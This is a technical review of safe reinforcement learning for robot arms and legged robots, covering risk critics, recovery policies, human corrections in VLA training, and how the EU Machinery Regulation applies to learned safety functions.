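$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t)=c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\right]$$

Here $c_t$ is 1 if the robot violates a safety rule at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The risk is 1 during a violation. Otherwise, it is the average risk at the next step multiplied by $\gamma=0.99$. An action that is certain to cause a violation ten steps later has a risk of $0.99^{10}$, or about 0.90. Training passes risk back to earlier actions in the same way as ordinary Q-values.

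For each proposed action, the critic outputs four numbers, $m$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They give the risk and the model uncertainty:

$$\hat Q_{\text{risk}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}},\qquad \sigma^2_{\text{epi}}=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

The number $\nu$ acts roughly like a count of relevant examples, so uncertainty falls as $\nu$ rises. To discourage the network from always producing a large $\nu$, training adds a penalty equal to the prediction error multiplied by $2\nu+\alpha$, so the same error is penalized more when the predicted uncertainty is low.

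The recovery policy takes over if either number is too high:

$$\hat Q_{\text{risk}}\ge 0.65\quad\text{or}\quad \sigma^2_{\text{epi}}\ge 0.45$$

These are the thresholds for the USB task. The following table traces one insertion with invented values for risk and uncertainty. The arm makes this check ten times a second, so each row stands for one of many steps:

| Situation | Proposed action | Risk | Uncertainty | Policy that acts |
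|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug held clear of the board | Move towards the slot | 0.08 | 0.10 | Task |
| Plug resting on the rim of the slot | Push down | 0.78 | 0.15 | Recovery, which lifts the plug |
| Plug just above the rim | Move sideways | 0.20 | 0.12 | Task |
| Loose cable in an unusual position | Move past the cable | 0.25 | 0.60 | Recovery, which backs away |
| Plug clear of the cable | Approach from the other side | 0.15 | 0.30 | Task |
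| Plug lined up with the slot | Push down | 0.12 | 0.10 | Task |

The arm can push down over the slot but not on the rim, a distinction that a fixed limit on downward movement couldn't make. At the cable, the critic might output $m=-1.1$, $\nu=1$, $\alpha=3$ and $\beta=1.2$. The risk is then 0.25, which would be acceptable alone, but the uncertainty of $1.2/(1\times2)=0.60$ exceeds the threshold. With four times as much evidence ($\nu=4$), the uncertainty would be 0.15 and the task policy would stay in control.

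The risk threshold of 0.65 is more permissive than it may look. If we read the critic's output as a probability, an action with an even chance of causing a violation at the next step has a risk of about 0.5, so the robot carries it out. A certain violation triggers the recovery policy only when it is at most 42 steps, or about four seconds, away. Shithil and Liu chose the thresholds because they separated safe from unsafe actions well in recorded runs, not because 0.65 is an acceptable chance of damage.

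### What people taught the arm

The arm had a great deal of help before its first learning session, nearly all of it from people:

- People supplied failure demonstrations for the critic and marked the moment when each failure began.
- They steered the arm from near-failures back to safety 200 times, and the recovery policy learned from these recordings. Its training rewarded low predicted risk and kept it close to what the people had done.
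- They recorded 50 successful insertions for the task policy.
- They used another 50 successful and 50 failed runs to set the two thresholds.

The recovery policy learned entirely from recordings. Shithil and Liu didn't want it to learn by trial and error on the arm, because the policy operates close to failure, where a wrong move is most likely to break something.

### Results on the real arm

Shithil and Liu compared six methods. Each method trained in three separate sessions of three hours, and after each session the final policy attempted 50 insertions. An unsafe event meant that the arm entered a forbidden region of the motherboard or pressed too hard, though they don't give the force limit in newtons. A long continuous failure counted as one event. These are the averages, with the standard deviation over the three sessions:

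| Method | Protection during learning | Unsafe events per session | Success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERL, a system for training real robots | None | 56 ± 7 | 71% ± 3 |
| Soft actor-critic | None | 49 ± 4 | 61% ± 3 |
| Soft actor-critic with a cost penalty | Penalty only | 37 ± 6 | 70% ± 4 |
| SQRL-style critic | Recovery when risk is high | 35 ± 3 | 68% ± 4 |
| SEVI without uncertainty | Recovery when risk is high | 32 ± 5 | 66% ± 4 |
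| SEVI | Recovery when risk or uncertainty is high | 15 ± 4 | 83% ± 3 |

The arm had 15 unsafe events with SEVI, 57.1% fewer than the 35 it had with the SQRL-style critic. Both critics used SEVI's recovery policy, so the experiment compares only the critics and doesn't test the original SQRL method. Even with SEVI, the arm had an unsafe event about once every 12 minutes.

The uncertainty check seems to account for most of the improvement. Without it, SEVI had 32 events, which is within the margin of error of the SQRL-style critic's count. The full version also succeeded more often, so the extra caution didn't reduce task success here. One likely reason is that an arm that gets stuck less often spends more of its three hours practising useful movements.

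The advantage was smaller in simulation. When the arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack, unsafe events fell from 220 with the SQRL-style critic to 154. When it had to fit a nut onto a peg, they fell only from 358 to 310. Failures in that task can happen while the arm grips, carries or inserts the nut, which makes them harder to predict.

Shithil and Liu also tested the critic by itself on recorded USB runs. In familiar conditions, it flagged 82% of the unsafe runs and correctly passed 86% of the safe ones. When they added unfamiliar objects and moved the cables, it flagged only 57% of the unsafe runs. The version without uncertainty flagged 54%, so the uncertainty estimate caught few extra unsafe runs in the conditions it was designed for. It did appear to reduce false alarms, as the share of safe runs correctly passed was 64% without it and 91% with it. The hand-over rule alone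 can't explain this improvement, since adding a second trigger can only produce more alarms. The two versions must also have differed in some other way.

SEVI's advertised speed advantage matters little on this robot. Its critic takes 2.6 milliseconds per decision, compared with 8.2 for an ensemble of five networks, but the arm acts only once every 100 milliseconds.

### Somebody has to produce the failures

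Shithil and Liu state that SEVI gives no formal guarantee of avoiding violations. The critic and the recovery policy are both learned from limited data, and nobody has shown that the predicted risks are correct. SEVI therefore belongs at Level I on Brunke and colleagues' scale, and the evidence for its safety is the count of unsafe events.

That count leaves out the failures that people produced beforehand. SEVI had about 41 fewer unsafe events per session than SERL, but setting its thresholds alone took 50 failed runs. A separate experiment used 250 more runs in which the arm got stuck between two video ports. The critic's uncertainty about that spot fell as the number of training examples rose from 20 to 200, which is good evidence that the estimate measures a lack of data. The experiment also shows that a critic may need many failures to learn about one small part of a motherboard.

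These failures are probably gentler than accidents during learning, because a person controls or watches the arm and can stop it. They are also more worthwhile the more often engineers reuse the critic. But Shithil and Liu collected new demonstrations and set new thresholds for each task, so their experiments don't test whether knowledge of danger carries over between tasks. The evidence that it does comes mainly from simulations such as SQRL's.

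A laboratory can jam a plug 50 times to collect examples, but it can't do the same for dangers such as crushed fingers. For those, engineers would have to use simulated injuries or near misses.

### When caution prevents learning

SEVI's uncertainty check can also block useful exploration. Suppose the quickest way to insert the plug is to tilt it first, but none of the recordings contain a tilted plug. The uncertainty is high, so the recovery policy takes over whenever the arm starts to tilt the plug, and the arm never learns that tilting is harmless.

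In SOOPER, the race car's model kept learning, so its uncertainty about a manoeuvre could shrink as the car practised similar ones. Shithil and Liu train SEVI's critic before the session and describe no updates during it, which would leave unfamiliar actions permanently blocked. This did little visible harm in the USB task, probably because the 50 successful demonstrations already showed a workable method. It would matter more if the robot had to discover a method itself.

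The recovery policy learned from near-failures that people had chosen to record, so when it takes over because a situation is unfamiliar, its training may not have covered that situation either. Backing away is often sensible for an arm, but not if a cable has caught on the gripper.

### How interventions distort learning

Taking control away from a policy also affects what it learns. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) study this problem for PPO, a popular algorithm that makes actions more likely if they led to better results than expected. PPO assumes that the current policy chose every action. If a recovery policy chose some of them, PPO updates the current policy as if it had chosen those too.

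Soft actor-critic and similar algorithms, including the one SEVI uses, can learn from actions that another policy chose. Recovery RL records the proposed action. Daneshmand and colleagues accept that this makes sense for such algorithms, but show that it biases PPO.

Their correction leaves the recovery policy's steps out of one part of the calculation:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_t \mathbb{1}[s_t\in\mathcal{R}]\ \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right)r(\tau)\right]$$

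$\mathcal{R}$ is the safe region, where the learning policy $\pi_\theta$ has control, and $r(\tau)$ is the return of the whole run $\tau$. The term $\mathbb{1}[s_t\in\mathcal{R}]$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which to change the policy's parameters $\theta$. Suppose a walking robot lunges at step 9, leaves the safe region, and falls at step 20 even though the recovery policy has taken over. The fall lowers $r(\tau)$, so the update still penalizes the lunge, but it leaves out the terms for the recovery policy's actions from step 10 onwards.

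This correction alone doesn't teach the learner how to behave in danger, since it skips exactly those steps. The researchers therefore also train the policy to imitate the recovery actions, but only from recoveries that worked. These are the average numbers of falls over ten simulated training runs per method:

| Simulated robot | PPO without recovery | Recovery RL adapted to PPO | SafeExplorer | Reduction from PPO | Reduction if recovery training counts |
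|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional runner | 3,899 | 1,298 | 15 | 255 times | 21.3 times |
| Ant, a four-legged figure | 37,600 | 51,987 | 866 | 43 times | 2.0 times |
| Unitree Go1 quadruped | 17,458 | 1,753 | 830 | 21 times | 2.8 times |

The last column is the fairest comparison for a robot that trains only once, because each recovery policy also had to learn by falling. For Ant, the figures imply about 18,000 falls during that earlier training. Engineers could do that training in simulation or reuse the recovery policy for several tasks, which would bring the reduction in falls closer to the larger reductions. Hundreds of falls would still be too many for most real robots, and Daneshmand and colleagues don't claim that the method is practical on hardware.

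A weak recovery policy can also make falls more frequent, as it did on Ant. There, 8.7% of the recovery policy's interventions ended in a fall, and the robot fell more often with the adapted version of Recovery RL than with PPO alone. On another simulated robot, a poor recovery policy led to about three times as many falls as PPO and prevented the robot from learning its task. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend that, before any task training begins, researchers measure how often the recovery policy prevents a fall.

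## Demonstrations and human corrections: robots that make coffee and fold laundry

SEVI's arm relied on a learned recovery policy to take over when something went wrong. In much recent work on robot manipulation, a person does this instead. The person first demonstrates the task, then watches the robot practise and takes control when it is about to fail.

Demonstrations reduce the number of actions a robot has to try. Suppose an arm starts 15 centimetres from a socket, moves 1 centimetre per step and earns a reward only when the plug is fully in. If it moves at random, it needs about 225 steps to get 15 centimetres from where it started, usually in the wrong direction. A policy that copies a few demonstrations gets within a few millimetres of the socket almost every time, so the robot only has to explore those last few millimetres.

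When a robot only copies demonstrations, a small error takes it into a situation that no demonstration covered, which makes another error more likely. If a task has 12 stages and the robot gets each one right 95% of the time, it finishes only 54% of its attempts. It also can't be expected to work faster than the people it learned from. Reinforcement learning can improve both reliability and speed, because the robot practises in the situations its own mistakes lead to.

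### SERL and HIL-SERL

Two systems made this combination practical on real arms. Luo, Hu and colleagues released SERL in 2024. It stores the demonstrations separately from the robot's own attempts and draws half of each training batch from each store. Every batch therefore contains examples from successful attempts, even if the robot has never succeeded by itself. This avoids the wait for a first lucky success that delayed the plug-inserting arm. SERL learned to insert circuit-board components, route cables and move objects in 25 to 50 minutes per task, with success rates at or near 100%.

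HIL-SERL, by Luo, Xu and colleagues, added a person who watches the robot and can take over at any moment to correct it. The corrections go into both stores. In 1 to 2.5 hours of training per task, robots learned to assemble parts of a computer, coordinate two arms and flip an object in a pan, again with success rates near 100%.

Later tests show where SERL and HIL-SERL struggle. SERL had the most unsafe events of the six methods in Shithil and Liu's USB experiment. Demonstrations had brought the arm close to the right behaviour, but nothing limited its actions after that. HIL-SERL has trouble with long tasks and little data. In *BEE*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave it 90 attempts at hanging up a bag of snacks, a task that takes up to a minute. It never succeeded, and the operator was in control more than 90% of the time. HIL-SERL trains a new policy for each task, and Zhao and colleagues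 acknowledge that 90 attempts are far too few to train one.

### How RECAP labels good and bad actions

A robot needs less practice if it starts with a model that can already do many tasks. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, builds vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot motions. In November 2025 it introduced a training method called RECAP and a model trained with it, $\pi^*_{0.6}$ (Amin, Aniceto et al., 2025).

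The model first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot, together with images and text from the web. It then learned from demonstrations of one task, such as making espresso. It practised the task only after these two stages, on a robot with two six-jointed arms and three cameras.

People mark each practice attempt as a success or a failure, and the reward follows from that:

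$$r_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{at the last step of a success}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failure}\\ -1 & \text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

$C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large number. A second network, the value function $V$, looks at the camera images and predicts the total reward still to come. If the robot is sure to succeed, that total is simply minus the number of steps left. (The program rescales the values to between −1 and 0, but whole steps are easier to follow.)

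The value function is then used to judge each action by what happened over the next 50 steps:

$$A_t=\sum_{k=t}^{t+49} r_k+V(o_{t+50})-V(o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$, and $A_t$ is called the advantage. Suppose the robot is folding a shirt and the value is −1,000. Fifty steps later, the value is −900. The advantage is $-50-900+1{,}000=50$, so the robot is 50 steps ahead of schedule. If a sleeve slips out of the gripper and the value instead falls to −1,100, the advantage is −150.

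The program labels an action positive if its advantage is above a threshold and negative otherwise. During practice, Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's own data counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was already reliable but slow, they allowed only about 10%. Human corrections always count as positive, which assumes that the operator never makes a bad correction.

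The model then trains on all the data, good and bad, with the label as an extra text input. In effect, it learns what good and poor actions look like in each situation. When the robot works, the program always supplies the positive label.

A small example shows why this improves the policy. Suppose that in 100 attempts, the robot picked up a cup by the rim 80 times and by the handle 20 times. If 30% of the rim grips and 80% of the handle grips were labeled good, there were 24 good rim grips and 16 good handle grips. A model asked for a good action therefore chooses the handle 16 times out of 40, or 40% of the time, which is twice as often as before. After another round of practice, that share would rise again.

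Choosing the handle becomes more likely only because the robot had already tried it. An action that never occurs in the data has no good examples to imitate, so the method tends to stay close to what people and earlier policies have done. This gives some protection against wild exploration, although a neural network can still produce a movement outside the data. Engineers can also strengthen the label's effect when the robot runs, but Amin and colleagues found that a strong setting can make the robot's motions too aggressive, and they mostly relied on the threshold instead.

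RECAP works in rounds. In each round, the robots collect a batch of attempts, some alone and some with an operator ready to intervene, and the team then retrains both networks. The policy doesn't change while the robot is moving. Engineers could therefore test each new policy before the robot practises with it, which they couldn't do if the robot updated its policy between actions.

### Coffee, laundry and boxes

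The robots practised five tasks. Throughput in this table means successful attempts per hour, and the comparisons are with the model before it practised on the robot:

| Task | Time limit | Practice attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 in each of two rounds, no corrections | Throughput up 50%, success above 90% |
| Fold 11 kinds of laundry | 500 s | 450 alone, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
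| Make a double espresso | 200 s | 414 alone, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved, success about 90% or more |
| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 s | 600 alone and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled, about 90% success at folding and at labelling |
| Fold one T-shirt with the collar up | 200 s | 600 in each of two rounds | 97% success |

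The laundry task includes 11 kinds of items, but the test figures are for button-up shirts, one of the hardest. In longer demonstrations, the robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

These are large improvements on difficult tasks, but the developer collected the data and ran the tests. The paper also contradicts itself on two points. The main text presents the collar experiment as learning without human corrections, but the appendix lists 658 corrected attempts alongside about 1,000 autonomous ones. For the boxes, the appendix describes the 600 autonomous attempts as demonstrations. So it is unclear how much of the improvement in those two tasks came from trial and error.

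Amin and colleagues report success and throughput but not the number of collisions, broken parts or near misses. The failure rate isn't a substitute, because it includes attempts that only ran out of time. An espresso attempt fails if the robot spills the coffee, drops the portafilter (the metal handle that holds the grounds) or takes longer than 200 seconds, and most box assembly failures were timeouts. The reward also applies the same penalty, $C_{\text{fail}}$, to every failure, whether the robot is too slow or drops the portafilter. In the acknowledgements, the researchers thank technicians for maintaining and repairing the robots but don't say what broke.

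The robots also needed a lot of supervision. People judged the attempts, reset the scene and made the corrections. The espresso task alone took 843 attempts, which would be about 47 hours if each lasted the full 200 seconds.

### RL Token and BEE

Retraining a model with billions of parameters after every batch is slow. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, April 2026) leaves the large model unchanged and trains a small network on top of it. The large model outputs a short sequence of movements and a compressed summary of its observations. The small network adjusts the movements and learns from the results, with a penalty for changing them too much.

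When a person intervenes, RL Token stores the correction in place of the model's proposal. Zhao and colleagues, several of whom work for the robot maker AgiBot, object that during training the small network then sometimes receives a human's action as the proposal to adjust, but after deployment it receives only the model's proposals. Their method, BEE, stores both the proposal and the correction, and learns how people tend to correct a given proposal.

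It also learns how consistent the corrections are for each joint. When people move a robot's shoulder almost identically every time but turn its wrist differently on each attempt, the shoulder movement probably matters and the exact wrist angle probably doesn't. BEE turns this into a limit on the policy:

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{(a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}\le\varepsilon$$

Here $a_i$ is one of the $D$ numbers in the policy's action, $\hat a_i$ is the predicted human correction and $\sigma_i$ is the predicted spread of such corrections. For phone charging, the limit $\varepsilon$ was 0.3. Suppose the action has only two numbers, with a spread of 0.1 for the shoulder and 0.3 for the wrist. If the policy differs from the predicted correction only at the wrist, by 0.1, the left side is about 0.06, which is within the limit. The same difference at the shoulder alone gives 0.5, which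 exceeds the limit.

This resembles the cost budget of a constrained Markov decision process, but it limits how far the robot departs from human habits, not how much harm it does. The robot regularly exceeded the limit during training. Zhao and colleagues expected this, because new corrections kept revealing situations in which the policy's actions differed from the operator's.

They compared BEE with RL Token and with DSRL, which steers an unchanged VLA model by adjusting the random noise it uses to generate actions. Each method had 90 attempts per real task and 45 in the simulated one. The columns on the right give the share of training steps in which a person was in control:

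| Task | Before practice | DSRL | RL Token | BEE | Human control, RL Token | Human control, BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug in a phone charger | 90.0% | 93.3% | 58.3% | 100% | 22.5% | 12.2% |
| Hang up a bag of snacks | 0% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 85.0% | 62.1% | 17.0% |
| Align a cloth with a frame | 36.7% | 31.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% | 85.3% | 65.3% |
| Place a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 30.0% | 76.7% | 90.0% | 26.2% | 27.4% |
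| Average | 38.8% | 42.1% | 57.5% | 91.2% | 49.0% | 30.5% |

BEE's lead is large, but its own developers ran the comparison. RL Token had no public code, so they wrote their own version, which reached 96.7% on the charger task with about three times as much data. The charger and cloth figures cover only the final, most delicate part of each task.

A robot that starts out competent can get worse with practice. On the charger task, the robot succeeded 90% of the time before practising, but only 58.3% after practising with RL Token and 63.3% after practising with DAgger, an older method that imitates corrections. Operators may have stopped expecting mistakes by the time such a decline happens. RL Token also made the robot jitter visibly early in training, and this kind of motion wears out gearboxes.

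Like Amin and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues report no damage or unsafe events, only success and human control.

### A person as the safety mechanism

In all these experiments, the main protection against accidents was a person watching the robot. In Zhao and colleagues' work, an operator took over whenever the robot was about to fail in a way it couldn't recover from.

Unlike the safety filters and critics in the earlier cases, a person can recognise a danger that nobody defined beforehand. She will stop the arm if a child reaches across the table, even though no barrier function accounts for children and no critic was trained on data that included them.

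She also reacts slowly. Suppose she needs 0.3 seconds to notice a problem and take control. In that time, a robot that receives 30 commands a second carries out nine more, and a gripper moving at 20 centimetres a second travels 6 centimetres. She can prevent a mistake that builds up gradually, such as a cup tilting as the robot carries it, but she can't stop a plug from cracking a socket once it is pressing on the rim.

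Nobody has measured how often operators miss a dangerous moment in these experiments, so their presence doesn't justify claiming any particular probability of safety. Human supervision of this kind falls short of Level II on Brunke and colleagues' scale. It may also become less reliable as the robot improves, since an operator who hasn't had to intervene for an hour is probably paying less attention.

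The share of time under human control is a poor measure of danger for the same reason. It can be low because the robot behaved well or because the operator let it take risks, and high because the robot was clumsy but harmless. During training on the cloth task, a person controlled the robot for about two thirds of the steps even with BEE. The robot was probably quite safe for most of that time, but largely because a person was choosing its actions.

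### One demonstration in place of an operator

Liu et al. tried to do without the operator. Their system, AutoSERL, builds on SERL and uses a single recorded demonstration to guide the robot. If the gripper strays more than 2 centimetres from the relevant stretch of the recorded path, a program steers it back, unless that would mean going backwards. If the gripper gets stuck near the object, the program returns it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. In most of the experiments, the guidance switched off permanently once the robot completed an attempt with fewer than ten interventions.

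They compared it with SERL and HIL-SERL, each of which started with 20 demonstrations:

| Task | AutoSERL, minutes to 50 successes out of 50 | HIL-SERL, minutes to the same result | SERL, successes out of 50 after AutoSERL's training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a USB plug | 8 | 6 | 20 |
| Insert a power plug | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Hang up a clothes hanger | 33 | 48 | 0 |
| Hang up a correction tape | 25 | 60 | 6 |
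| Hang up a spoon | 35 | 70 | 0 |
| Open a drawer with a hook | 45 | 45 | 0 |

The robot did more than replay the recording, since its learned policy needed 54 steps for the power plug and the demonstration took 99. But the objects were in the same place for every attempt in these comparisons, which makes a single path much more useful than it would be in a kitchen. People still judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

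The path keeps the robot clear of obstacles that the person recording it avoided, but not of anything that moves into the way later. The robot can also press a plug too hard while staying within 2 centimetres of the path. Liu et al. report success, training time and the number of automatic interventions, but not collisions or contact forces. Their results are good evidence that a program can replace an operator's guidance, but weaker evidence that it can replace the operator's judgement about danger.

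### Learning from imagined collisions

*SafeDojo* (2026) counts collisions, which is unusual among VLA projects. Its developers, at Peking University and other institutions, wanted a robot to learn to avoid obstacles without hitting any real ones. They adapted a video generator to predict what the robot's camera would see after each action, so the VLA model could practise inside the predicted video.

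Two more networks evaluate each imagined attempt. One estimates from the predicted images whether the robot is succeeding. The other estimates the probability that the robot touches an obstacle at each step. It learned this from simulated runs, half of which contained collisions. For the real robot, the researchers added 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and no examples of real accidents.

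For each situation the model imagines 16 attempts. The program scores each attempt's reward and collision cost relative to the other 15 and combines them:

$$A_i=A_i^{\text{reward}}-\eta A_i^{\text{cost}},\qquad \eta\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \eta+0.05\,(\bar c-0.2)\big)$$

The cost of an attempt is the average contact probability over its 16 riskiest steps. $\bar c$ is the average cost of the 16 attempts, and the budget is 0.2. If $\bar c$ is over budget, the weight $\eta$ rises and collisions count for more.

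In principle, this spares engineers the choice of a penalty weight, but $\eta$ moves so slowly that its starting value still mattered a great deal. With an average cost of 0.3, it rises by only 0.005 per update, and training lasted 20 to 100 updates. On one simulated task, the robot succeeded without a collision in 38% of attempts when $\eta$ started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. Ray and colleagues' objection to hand-picked penalties therefore also applies to the starting value of $\eta$.

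In simulated tests with obstacles near the target object, the robot completed 64.5% of its tasks, and 53.25% without touching an obstacle. The best competing method completed 45% without a collision. When the obstacles stood farther away but in the robot's path, an arrangement it hadn't trained on, the gap was only 0.12 percentage points (49.62% against 49.50%). Adding a barrier-function filter to an already trained model gave the worst results in both tests, partly because the robot then completed far fewer tasks.

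On real arms, across five tasks, the robot succeeded in 76% of trials and succeeded without a collision in 70%. It therefore hit something in at least 6% of trials, and perhaps in some of the failed ones too. The number of trials was modest, and a collision counts the same whether the arm brushes a box or knocks it off the table. Even so, the collision-free rate is more direct evidence about safety than the success rate alone. The reinforcement learning itself caused no real collisions because it took place in imagination.

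### Adapting without retraining

A robot can also change its behaviour as it works while its network stays fixed. *VLRLA* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a VLA model an added system that uses a memory of recent attempts and their rewards to help choose the next action. The system learned to use this memory from records of robots gradually getting better at a task.

In one test, the robot was told to put a power adapter "into the plate", but there were two plates and only one earned a reward. Its success rate rose after the first attempt, once it had learned whether its choice was right. This is the two-button problem, except that choosing the wrong plate does no damage.

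The gains in ordinary tasks were less even. With a starfruit, the original model succeeded in 40% of trials, while the adaptive version succeeded in 27% on its first attempt and 67% on its fourth, with only 15 runs. Shi and colleagues report success rates and no unsafe events. Their approach also makes a robot harder to check, since an inspector can't assume that a robot with an unchanged network will behave as it did before.

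### Which knowledge to transfer

Roboticists disagree about where a robot's starting knowledge should come from. Sergey Levine, a professor at Berkeley and a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, argues in his 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI* that substitutes such as simulation, videos of people and recordings made with hand-held grippers can't replace data from real robots. He compares them to a spork, which stands in for both a spoon and a fork and is worse than either. He says engineers must decide how to match the substitute to the real robot, and the robot can't learn whatever that match leaves out. He accepts substitutes as a supplement to plenty of real data.

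The best evidence for Levine's view is how little practice a pretrained model needs. After 90 attempts each at hanging up snacks, BEE reached 85% success and HIL-SERL stayed at zero. But BEE's model had also learned from at least 200 demonstrations of the task, and its pretraining included web images and text as well as robot data. Even so, it never succeeded before it practiced. The comparison supports pretraining followed by practice, but it doesn't test real data against simulated data. Levine also has a stake in the answer, as a co-author of SERL, HIL-SERL, RL Token and the RECAP paper.

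Ken Goldberg, another Berkeley roboticist, doubts that demonstrations can produce real data fast enough. In a 2025 article in *Science Robotics*, he describes a "100,000-year data gap", based on how long a person would need to read the text used to train a large language model. That is roughly 876 million hours, while 50,000 hours of robot demonstrations amount to less than six years. An hour of reading and an hour of folding laundry aren't equivalent, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale. If 10,000 robots each worked 2,000 hours a year, they would need about 44 years to close the gap.

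Goldberg's answer is to combine learning with conventional engineering. Robots built this way can become useful enough for companies to buy, and they then collect data as they work. Physical Intelligence's box-assembling robots are a small example, because they gathered their practice data where they were deployed. The earlier cases also support him, since most of the robots that learned on hardware relied on controllers or limits designed by engineers. The drawback for safety is that a robot that works well enough to sell should rarely have accidents, so its data will contain few examples of what to avoid.

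People who build simulated worlds can reply that their simulations supply accidents. *SafeDojo* argues that a robot should make its mistakes in a simulated world because a single unsafe contact can damage the robot or its surroundings. Robots have also learned to walk and grasp in simulation with far less practice on hardware, or none. The evidence is thinner for cloth, liquids and tight-fitting parts, where small errors in simulated contact matter more. *SafeDojo*'s lead also shrank to almost nothing when the obstacles moved, so what it learns about danger may not transfer far.

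Levine's argument is strongest for skills such as folding a shirt. Real shirts are available and mistakes do little harm, so there is little reason to settle for a substitute. The argument is much weaker for injuries, which nobody can record on purpose. Flawless demonstrations of making coffee don't show how hard the arm can press on someone's fingers before it hurts them.

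## Approval for work near people: the EU Machinery Regulation and learned robot behaviour

A company that wants to sell a coffee-making robot in Europe has to show that the robot is safe, and a high success rate doesn't show that. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, sets the safety requirements for machines sold or put to use in the EU, including robots. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. A note from the Northern Ireland Assembly confirms that an amendment of July 2026 left that date unchanged.

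Machines built specially for research and used temporarily in laboratories are exempt. The exemption probably covers a robot like LEO, but a company that builds robots for its own factory has the same duties as one that sells them.

The manufacturer must first try to design each hazard out of the machine, then add protection against the hazards that remain, and only then rely on warnings and training. The machine's design should also avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". It would therefore be hard to defend a product whose main safeguard is an operator who watches the robot for hours, ready to take control.

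### Who checks a learned safety function

For most machines, including ordinary robot arms, the manufacturer itself assesses the risks, documents how the design deals with them and declares that the machine complies. For a short list of products, it must also involve a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has authorised to assess such products.

That list includes components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The rule also applies to such systems when they are built into a machine, though the outside assessment then covers only the system, not the whole robot. The notified body may examine a sample of the design, audit the manufacturer's quality system or inspect an individual machine. The Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the European Commission, confirms in draft minutes from April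 2026 that a notified body must be involved.

A safety function carries out a protective measure, and its failure could increase a risk. A neural network that stops the arm when it detects a hand in a camera image performs a safety function, but a network that chooses how to pick up a cup normally doesn't.

It isn't always clear whether a learned behaviour has a safety function. The regulation also requires that nothing the machine is holding should fall or fly off. If a robot carries a heavy metal part above somebody's feet and only its learned grip keeps the part from falling, the manufacturer may struggle to argue that the grip has no safety function.

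### Frozen policies and policies that keep learning

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". The term clearly covers a network that keeps updating itself after sale, but it is harder to say whether it covers a network that learned during development and whose parameters were then frozen.

Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that frozen networks count too, because their behaviour was learned and can be unpredictable in new situations. Intertek sells assessments of AI systems, so it benefits from this broad reading, but the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, support it. They cite features such as opacity and dependence on data as reasons for outside assessment, and frozen networks have both.

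Other passages favour a narrower reading. The recitals exempt software that is incapable of learning or evolving and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen network can't learn, although it is debatable whether anybody "programmed" its responses. The safety requirements also refer to an "intended evolution" of behaviour during the machine's life, which suggests change after sale. I think the wording fits the narrower reading slightly better, but a manufacturer would take a considerable risk by relying on that reading.

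Official guidance hasn't settled the matter. According to the *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a web page by the compliance-software company IBF Solutions last updated on 11 November 2026, the Commission had released four chapters of its own guide, but the drafting group had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions. The Commission's guide won't be legally binding. *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, includes a sheet on the two categories for self-evolving systems, so the assessors are preparing for them as well.

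For a robot that isn't on the list for some other reason, the position is roughly this:

| Learned component | Does it need a notified body? |
|---|---|
| Frozen policy for a task, with separate protection for people | No |
| Policy for a task that keeps learning, with separate protection for people | No, but the limits on learning apply |
| Frozen network that performs a safety function | Disputed |
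| Network that performs a safety function and keeps learning | Yes |

Under the Regulation, neither a robot nor its operators may change the robot's settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase. A robot with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its "defined task and movement space", and it must be possible to correct it at any time. Its software-based safety systems must record data on their decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year.

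Some learning methods fit these rules badly. A method that only limits the average safety penalty per attempt still permits an occasional hard collision. SOOPER is one such method, and its limit holds with a chosen probability. A robot that accepts any verbal instruction also has no obvious "defined task". When the state of the art can't yet meet an objective, the regulation allows the manufacturer to fall short but requires it to come as close as possible.

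### Changes after sale

A manufacturer that expects its robot to learn or receive new software must include those changes in the original risk assessment. An unplanned change counts as a "substantial modification" if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the machine then needs either extra measures for stability or strength, or new protective devices that require changes to its safety controls. Whoever makes such a change must reassess the robot and take on the manufacturer's duties.

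Suppose a warehouse retrains a walking robot to carry 20 kilograms instead of 10. The retraining isn't a substantial modification if the manufacturer planned for it and showed that the robot stays stable. But if nobody planned for it and the robot now needs a wider base to stay upright, the retraining is a substantial modification, and the warehouse becomes responsible for the result.

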